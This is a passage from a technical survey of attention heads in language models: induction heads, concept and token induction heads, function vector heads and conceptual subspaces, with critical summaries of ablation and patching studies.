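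$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_m \lambda_m\,(q_m^\top x_i)(k_m^\top x_j)$$

A term adds a lot to the score only if the destination's hidden state has a large component along $q_m$ and the source's has a large component along $k_m$. The invented head that gave "slept" a score of 2 for "cat" has one term, in which $q_1$ is the verb direction, $k_1$ is the noun direction and $\lambda_1$ is 2. The $v_m$ directions determine how much the head moves from a source, because the vector it moves has length $\sqrt{\sum_m \omega_m^2 (v_m^\top x_j)^2}$ before the attention weight shrinks it.

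In Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors for words with more information tended to extend further along the strongest $k$ and $v$ directions. Heads are therefore more likely to attend to these words and to move larger vectors from them. A further check used a sample of 20% of the heads in Llama 3 8B.

The singular vectors can also give clues about what a head matches. Cho and colleagues had a language model describe the texts in which each direction was most active, and tested whether the description predicted activity in other texts. In head 25 of layer 11, one $q$ direction responds to words about festivals, and its paired $k$ direction to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", which the researchers interpret as turning an ordinary vegetable into a Halloween pumpkin. Setting that pair's $\lambda$ to zero weakened the attention. The head is not specific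 to Halloween, since another of its pairs responds to phrases about where someone or something is from.

The test shows only that the pair contributed to the score, because removing a positive term from a sum always lowers the total. It doesn't confirm the description or show that the head affects the model's predictions. Many directions got a score of zero for their descriptions, and Cho and colleagues warn that high scores prove little, because the same method can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. The formula also omits the position-dependent rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys.

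Even so, the decomposition describes a head better than a map of words does, because it refers to properties of hidden states. The Halloween example, from layer 11 of 16, links two words by topic, which is closer to word-linking than to grammar. An example from layer 2 pairs years and numbers with the strings "pre" and "post". The researchers chose these examples for illustration, so they are at most weak evidence that matches become more conceptual with depth.

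### A modified word-linking account

The measurements support the word-linking account more strongly for some source words than for others. When a head attends from "it" to "animal", the source is a specific noun, and its hidden state probably still represents an animal. When a head attends to "it", the label is much less informative, because the pronoun's position may by then hold mostly content from elsewhere. Cho and colleagues suggest that such words may become sources once they have absorbed enough context, but they leave this for future work.

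A head may attend to a position without using its word, even when the position still represents that word well. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend to the second "John", and a name should be fairly stable by Cho and colleagues' measure. But these heads mainly collect information there about the repetition, which may be only a small part of the hidden state.

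## Induction heads that match by similarity instead of identity

Like the S-inhibition heads, induction heads depend on what earlier heads wrote, but they use it to select where to attend.

### The two-head circuit

Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley sighed and Mrs", with each word as one token. "Dursley" is a reasonable guess for the next token, because it followed "Mrs" the first time. Two heads in different layers produce this guess:

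1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Dursley", it writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" forms its query from "Mrs". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" to the second "Mrs", which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

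| Position | Token | What the previous-token head wrote there | Matches "Mrs"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mrs | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | Dursley | previous token was "Mrs" | yes |
| 3 | sighed | previous token was "Dursley" | no |
| 4 | and | previous token was "sighed" | no |
| 5 | Mrs | previous token was "and" | no |

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output changes another head's keys. In Q-composition, the output changes the queries, as when the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. In V-composition, a head copies information that an earlier head copied from somewhere else.

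The algebra is short. Let $t_j$ be the vector of the token at position $j$, and let $P$ be the OV circuit of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the previous position, the hidden state at $j$ contains $t_j + P\,t_{j-1}$. The induction head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ then includes the term

$$t_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, P \, t_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before the source. The source's own token $t_j$ doesn't appear in it.

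An induction head that attends from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" would attend to the same position if the text had "Mrs Potter" or "Mrs seventeen" there. The word at that position determines what the head copies but has almost no effect on where it attends. This is a problem for the word-linking account, because a reader could mistake the line from "Mrs" to "Dursley" in an attention map for a link between a title and a surname. Elhage and colleagues also ran their two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions, although random tokens have no grammatical relations.

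The circuit can be very simple. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two layers of one head each to recall which label had followed an item. They proved that training could change the weights of a further simplified version in only 19 independent ways. Three of these became large, one for each step of the circuit, and a model restricted to those three learned the task slightly faster.

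Larger models have variants of the induction head. Two of the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, which lets them match more than one token of context. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first "Mrs" to the second "Mrs", and the induction head then attends to the position after the first.

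### The link to learning from context

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

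Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and it must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). They looked for such heads in 34 models during training and present six lines of evidence for a link between these heads and in-context learning. Three test the link directly. The others are examples of heads that do more than copy, an argument from how the circuit works, and the similarity of the measurements in small and large models.

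First, induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the advantage at the 500th token rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of prediction loss, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, never improved much.

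The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads would cause. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During this period of training, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

Next, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

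The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. This mixing replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

Finally, they ablated heads in small models. In those without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They had no ablations for their large models, which is the main gap in the argument. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

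| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models (up to 13 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues suggest another plausible explanation for the sudden change in the large models, which is that it may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then form alongside other useful circuits. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two events that seem simultaneous could be some way apart in training.

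Their measure also misses large differences in ability between models. After the sudden change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4 nats, although the larger one is much better at learning a task from examples. Most of the larger model's advantage arises within the first ten tokens of a text, before the measure begins. A mechanism that explains the score may therefore explain little of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

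### Matching across languages and categories

The matching term in the induction circuit is a dot product, so it doesn't require identical tokens. Suppose the matrices in the term multiply to 10 times the identity, and the vectors for "Mrs" and "Madame" are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). When the current token is "Mrs", a source preceded by "Mrs" scores 10 and one preceded by "Madame" scores 9. If the text has no earlier "Mrs" and 100 other sources score 0, the token after "Madame" gets about 99% of the attention. Olsson and colleagues write this pattern as $[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$, where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$.

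Which tokens count as similar depends on the vectors that earlier layers produce. If those layers give an English word and its French translation similar vectors, the same circuit can match across languages. Later work describes concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words, and a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches words by rhyme.

Olsson and colleagues give three examples from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. All three heads meet the definition of an induction head based on random tokens. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight on the token that induction would pick.

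| Head | Layer | Prefix matching | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Abstract categories | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head works on a sentence given in English, then French, then German. While the model produces the German version, the head attends to the English and French words that correspond to the next German word. It follows the word order of each language, so its attention doesn't always move forward one position at a time. Its copying score is low, and it doesn't always raise the probability of the right word directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output.

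The third head was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0", "June grape: 1", "purple frog: 2" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", even though only the latter shares a word with it. So the head matched lines by their combination of two categories rather than by a link between related words.

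These examples don't show a steady progression from words to concepts across the layers, because the translation head is 14 layers before the one that copies literally. The third head's position is unclear, since the paper gives its layer as 8 in a table and 26 in the text. The three heads were also hand-picked from one model, so their order may be a coincidence.

### Semantic induction heads

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for heads that output a word related to the one they attend to. When attending to "pen" in the phrase "nice pen", an ordinary induction head makes "pen" more likely, while a semantic induction head makes "nice" more likely because "nice" modifies "pen".

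They tested InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, on 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations between entities. For each related pair, they considered only cases where a head at some later token gave the first word of the pair more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They then converted the head's output into probabilities $p_k$ for the tokens that had already appeared in the text, and calculated

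$$q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p}) \qquad\qquad a = \frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_k$, and $o$ is the second word of the pair. The relation index $a$ is the second word's share of the total boost that the head gives to earlier tokens. The head's score is the average of $a$ over all cases. The printed formula computes the output from the hidden state at the later token, but the definition requires the hidden state at the attended word. This may be a notation error, but if the calculation used the printed formula, the score would not measure what the head moved.

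For grammar, Ren and colleagues tested subjects, objects and modifiers. The best heads scored close to 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat less for modifiers. When they replaced the second word with the text's tenth token, every head scored below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the scores for subjects were spread over more heads. One head in layer 2 often scored highest for several grammatical relations, so the relations can't each be assigned a separate head.

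Ren and colleagues also tested seven relations from knowledge graphs: part of, used for, feature of, kind of, compared with, used to evaluate, and joined with. For each relation, between 5 and 15 heads had high scores. Since many entities were several tokens long, they replaced each entity with a capital letter, and they also deleted the most common function words. The letters don't show how the entities are related, so the heads must have relied on the rest of the sentence, or possibly on the letters' positions. They don't report a baseline for these relations that would rule out position.

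Semantic induction heads also link related words, but not in the same way as BERT's object head, where attention connects the two words directly. A semantic induction head can attend to one related word from any later token, and its OV circuit then promotes the other word. An attention map would therefore show only half of the relation.

To study how these heads develop, Ren and colleagues trained a separate model with 20 layers. It learned to use context in three stages:

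- *Better predictions later in a text.* These improved from the start of training.
- *The right format.* After about 400 training steps (1.6 billion tokens), the model answered with a number when the examples did.
- *The right answer.* From about 1,000 to 2,000 steps, it began to apply the rule behind the examples, such as a label that depends on whether the fruit or the month comes first.

Some heads' relation scores rose from the start, and others began to rise at 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Copying scores started to rise at 200 steps, and some fell again from about 1,000. Ren and colleagues infer that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in learning from context, but the evidence for this is weak. They chose to plot heads whose scores had increased, and because some scores rose early and others late, at least one was likely to match each stage of that learning. They also didn't remove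 any heads to test whether the model could still learn from context.

### How much induction heads explain

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) provided the missing ablations on larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B (32 layers of 32 heads) and InternLM2-20B (48 layers of 48 heads) by prefix matching on random tokens, then replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

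In one task, the model had to distinguish sequences like "X H X H" from random letters. In another, it labelled word pairs, for example "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The two-class version left out examples that were too similar to the question, such as "mango monkey" when the question was "mango shark". The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50% with two classes and 25% with four.

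| Task | Model | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two classes, 10 examples | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
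| Word pairs, four classes, 20 examples | Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| | InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

This is strong causal evidence that the heads matter in models of this size. Removing just the top 1% also reduced the benefit of examples in most of the ordinary language tasks tested. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, Llama-3-8B lost 63.8% of that benefit, compared with 11.8% when random heads were removed.

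To test what the heads do, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed a similar one. Accuracy usually fell about as far as when they removed the heads. In InternLM2-20B it fell further, possibly because a blocked head still has to distribute all its attention and so copies from the wrong places.

In the word-pair tasks, "similar" meant the same category. One head in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B attended from the end of "grape" to words that had followed other fruits. But the block also covered labels, which always follow a colon. A head that only matched identical tokens would attend to those labels too, so the drop in accuracy could reflect either kind of matching. The attention from "grape" is better evidence for matching by category, though Crosbie and Shutova examined such attention patterns only by eye, in a few heads.

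Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism for in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested this by ignoring the loss, during training, on every token that an induction circuit could predict. The models had fewer and weaker induction heads and copied much less from context, but they still learned to do tasks from examples when the answer wasn't in the text. This ability also emerged without the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had observed, so the fact that it usually appears at the same time as induction heads is weaker evidence of a causal link than it first seemed.

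*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes learning from examples mainly to function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function vector heads, so its ablations of one kind leave out the top 2% of heads for the other. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, and some of the damage they observed may have come from removing heads that also represent the task. Most induction heads were in the early-middle layers of the models, and the function vector heads were slightly deeper.

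## Heads that copy word meanings and heads that carry the task

An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, which is awkward for a task like translation. The French "pommes de terre" takes several tokens and the English "potatoes" takes two, "pot" and "atoes", so their tokens don't line up. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that language models also have induction heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They call these concept induction heads, and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

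The title comes from a theory of reading in which people can either sound a word out or recognise it whole. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could access the meanings of words but not their letters. Removing token heads from a language model had a similar effect.

### Scoring heads by what they copy

Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to look for concept heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which each have 32 layers of 32 heads. A word can span several tokens, as "waxwing" does with "w", "ax" and "wing".

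1. The clean prompt is a string of random tokens ending in "bar", then "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and finally "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break, so nothing in the text suggests that "ax" should follow the final "w".
3. The researchers run the corrupted prompt, but patch in one head's output from the clean run at the second "bar".
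4. They record how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

The concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average rise over a set $C$ of 1,024 names, where $c_2$ is a name's second token:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}) \Big)$$

A head that copied only the next token would not help here, because it would promote "w", which the prompt already contains. To raise the probability of "ax", a head has to supply information about more of the word. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of a name and measures how much the patch raises the probability of the first random token at the patched position.

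Few heads score highly on both measures. Across all heads, the two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. To check that concept heads don't copy just any run of tokens, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second token of a random sequence. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third as large as for names.

Single heads have tiny effects, however. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 14.1, raises the probability by 0.11 percentage points, and the next head's effect is about a tenth of that. The order of the lower-ranked heads therefore depends on very small differences, and the best evidence comes from experiments that remove or patch many heads together.

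### Attention to the next token or the end of the word

Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into three tokens, "window", "p" and "ane". Suppose it is repeating the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane" and has just reached the "the" before "windowpane". The top token heads attend to "window" in the first copy of the phrase, since that is the next token. The top concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the next word.

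To test this more widely, Feucht and colleagues repeated random tokens that had earlier come before a name, and measured how much each head attended to the last token of that name. For comparison, they measured attention to the next token in random sequences. Like Kobayashi and colleagues, they accounted for the length of the value vectors.

In Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last token of a name (0.44). The correlations were also significant in the other models. But attention to the ends of names accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in concept copying (0.44² ≈ 0.19). Some heads attend to both kinds of token. Head 11.2, the third-highest token head, also attends to "ane", and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", whether that is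 a token or a word.

Grammar can't explain why the concept heads attend to the ends of words, because they also attend to the end of a name when the tokens before it are random. But a map of their attention would be easy to misread as grammatical. It would show a line from "the" to "ane", the end of "windowpane". Research on token erasure suggests that "ane" represents the whole word by this layer, which would make the line look like a link between a determiner and its noun.

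### Depth of the two kinds of copying

The top 16 concept heads in each model cluster in the early-to-middle layers, whereas the top 16 token heads, which copy literal tokens, are scattered and more likely to be in late layers. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, while the top token heads include some in layers 9, 18 and 21. This doesn't fit the idea that attention moves from words to concepts with depth, since the token heads should then come first.

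Part of this difference follows from how the scores work. The patch changes a head's output at "bar", but the concept copying score depends on the probability at the next position, "w". Information can only travel from "bar" to "w" through heads in later layers. A head in the last layer must therefore score exactly zero, and other late heads are unlikely to score high, even if they copy whole words. The token copying score has no such limit. The results are good evidence that models can copy meanings well before their last layers, but weak evidence that late heads don't also copy them.

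The depth of token heads also depends on the measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens and found them mostly in early-middle layers, although their 12 models included Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. A score based on the next token's probability may favour late heads because they write directly to the final prediction.

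### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads of one kind at a time and tested what the models could still do. Each prompt contained two numbered lists of ten words, such as French words followed by their English translations, and stopped at the "10." of the second list. The model had to supply the last word, and the researchers scored the first token of its answer. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

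| Task | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying English words | Stays high | Stays high |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |

Llama-2-7b can translate without the token heads and copy nonsense without the concept heads, and either kind of head is enough to copy English words. This is strong evidence that the model has two ways of copying.

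The researchers chose the concept heads for their effect on multi-token names, so the contrast might only reflect word length. To check this, they repeated the test with words of one, two and three tokens. The pattern was weaker for single-token words but still present, so token heads may also help translate words that have only one token.

In the other models, the two kinds of head had less distinct roles. Llama-3-8b seemed to use both for capitalising words. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also reduced accuracy on random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they point out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

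In these lists, the number before each word is the same both times. A concept head could therefore find the right word by matching "10." exactly, and would then only need to copy the word's meaning. The ablations are evidence of abstraction in the OV circuit, but they don't show that the QK circuit matches by meaning, as it seems to in the head that Olsson and colleagues tested on months, colours, animals and fruits.

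Llama-2-7b also began to paraphrase when it lost its top 32 token heads. Instead of repeating "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as different code with the same result. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether. But the other three models' versions of the code were wrong, and Pythia's paraphrases were poor, though they improved when the researchers removed only 16 heads. When asked to repeat a list of English words, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b no longer produced any of them.

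### Moving a meaning into another language

If concept heads copy meanings, their outputs should work in more than one language. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and saved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads at the last token. They patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and repeated the patch for each token the model generated.

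The model often answered with the Chinese translation of the word in the Spanish prompt. If the Spanish word meant "child", for example, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". The patch therefore changed the concept without changing the output language. It worked best with about 80 heads, or 8% of the total. Ablation also best separated translation from copying nonsense when it removed about that many heads. Patching had similar effects in Llama-3-8b and between other pairs of languages.

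This is good causal evidence that the heads carry a word's meaning in a form the model can express in several languages. It also means that information about which language to use must come mainly from elsewhere.

### Heads that carry the task

A model given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small set of heads, called function vector heads, that carry this information to the end of the prompt. Some research on symbolic induction heads, which operate on abstract roles, concerns the same heads.

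Todd and colleagues found them in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task, each with several worked examples, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the shuffled prompts again, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

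They then chose the set $A$ of heads with the largest effect across all tasks and added up their average outputs $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell h}$ for task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell h}$$

This sum is the function vector. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, Todd and colleagues used ten heads, mostly in the early-middle layers. From the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". An attention map would therefore link the new question to earlier answers that may be unrelated to it. The heads carry the relation between each question and its answer, which no single word on the map expresses.

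To test the vectors, the researchers added them to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through each model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. It covers only questions the model answered correctly when given ten good examples.

| Model | Layers | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
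| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of "x", GPT-J never produced the word's opposite without the antonym vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it. Adding a vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers processing in later layers. These heads are therefore very abstract in one sense, but they act early enough that later layers do most of the processing.

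Feucht and colleagues compared function vector heads with concept heads by patching each between translation prompts. When they patched function vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian prompt, Llama-2-7b translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads had the reverse effect, changing the concept but not the output language.

The contrast is less consistent across language pairs. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the Japanese-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Patching concept heads was least effective for the French-English and German-Russian pair, where patching function vector heads worked best. Switching the answer to English may also have been unusually easy because the models trained mostly on English. The two groups also overlap, since the highest-scoring concept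 head in both Llama models is also the highest-scoring function vector head by a large margin.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with ordinary induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the 2% of heads with the highest scores for each kind. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But a head with a high score for one kind usually had a fairly high score for the other, around the 90th to 95th percentile.

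Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten examples of a task followed by a new question, for 19 tasks. Removing the induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had also found. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads in place, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with the size of the model, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

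The results differ on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the advantage at the 500th token of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Induction heads therefore do help models use context, but this measure can improve even when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads seemed to increase it, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

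Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, but they found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one. The heads may instead still do induction alongside something else, which would lower their induction scores. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is evidence against this explanation.

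The models' accuracy on tasks with examples began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads formed, so function vector heads can't explain that first improvement. In the fully trained models, though, the ablations are good evidence that function vector heads matter more than token induction heads.

The contribution of concept heads is less clear. Yin and Steinhardt used random tokens to identify induction heads, so they mostly found heads that copy tokens. They also spared the top function vector heads, which probably included the top concept head in Llama 2 7B. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads may be more broadly relevant to learning from context than token heads, but ablating both groups separately, with the overlap excluded, would test this better.

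### Whether "concept" means more than a multi-token word

Feucht and colleagues define concepts as words and names that span several tokens, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. The translation experiments show that concept heads copy more than a sequence of tokens. A follow-up tested whether what these heads copy also has the structure expected of meanings.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to China". They took one hidden state for each word from Llama-2-7b and multiplied it by the sum of the OV circuits of the 80 top concept heads:

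$$L = \sum_{(\ell,h)\in \text{top 80}} W_O^{\ell h}\, W_V^{\ell h}$$

This keeps roughly the information that the concept heads would copy. They then calculated Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the closest word in the task was Beijing. The answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The method did better on spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, when it used the token heads' circuits.

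Concept heads therefore pick out aspects of meaning, such as which country a city belongs to or whether a family word is male or female. The split between concept and token heads follows meaning fairly closely. Both concept and token circuits could turn a singular noun into a plural, which changes its meaning as well as its spelling, but only token circuits worked for verbs, as in "search" and "searches". For three kinds of grammatical change, including "big" to "bigger", neither set did better than the sum of all heads' OV circuits. The study covers only one model, and it measured what the heads' matrices can extract, not what the heads copy when the model processes ordinary text.

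*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied the same model on ordinary sentences that repeat an item, as the title does. It examined the heads that Feucht and colleagues had found most important for induction. These heads attended to the repeated item but not to the corresponding item in control sentences. Attention was strongest when the repeated phrase was worded the same way both times.

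All of this supports reading "concept" as the meaning of a word or name. The evidence is different for a concept such as "opposite", which is a relation between words. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether function vectors represent such relations independently of how a prompt presents them. They tested seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models, using three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

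Function vectors turned out to depend heavily on format. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. So the researchers searched for other heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts demonstrated the same relation. The score for a head is

$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\cos(v_i, v_j),\; s_{ij}\big)$$

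where $v_i$ is the head's output for prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ demonstrate the same relation and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of the 1,050 prompts. Adding up the outputs of the best heads gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. These are not the concept heads of Feucht and colleagues, which copy the meaning of a word.

The two kinds of vector come from mostly different heads at similar depths. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two lists of top 20 heads had none in common, and the lists of top 100 shared only six.

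To compare their effects, the researchers used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French. Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B responded to "salty" with the start of a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

| Format that the vector came from | With a function vector | With a concept vector |
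| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of "sucré" (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The general pattern was similar to this example. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed. That consistency is better evidence of abstraction than the similarity scores, which were bound to be high because the researchers had selected the heads for high scores.

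But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and patching single heads did not identify these heads as important. These heads may recognise the task while function vector heads carry it out, or they may be a backup that the model rarely needs. Either way, the most abstract representation of a relation apparently doesn't contribute most to the answer. The result also qualifies Todd and colleagues' finding that their vectors worked with 20 question-and-answer templates, because those templates were much more alike than open questions and multiple choice are.

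### Heads that feed a shared conceptual subspace

A third approach is to start from the hidden states and look for the heads that shape them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions and asked for the word described, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3.1 70B was right 74.6% of the time with one example and 88.0% with 24.

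Xu and colleagues found a subspace (a set of directions in the hidden states) in which the relations between objects stay much the same from the middle layers to the late ones. They call it a conceptual subspace, and it emerges at around layers 36 to 40 of 80.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, they corrupted part of a prompt and restored only the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace. When they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, this recovered up to 91% of the lost performance at around layer 40. When they corrupted the description in the question, it recovered up to 98% at around layer 42 and still 82% at layer 78. Recovery then dropped sharply in layer 79, where the model probably turns the concept into a particular token. The survey of GPT-2 small found a similar return to concrete words near the end of that model.

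Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less performance, but that is a weak comparison. Xu and colleagues built their subspace from the directions in which hidden states vary most, and a random subspace contains little of that variation. Replacing another high-variance part of the hidden state might also have restored much of the performance. Removing the subspace reduced accuracy but did not eliminate it, so the model has other ways to reach the answer.

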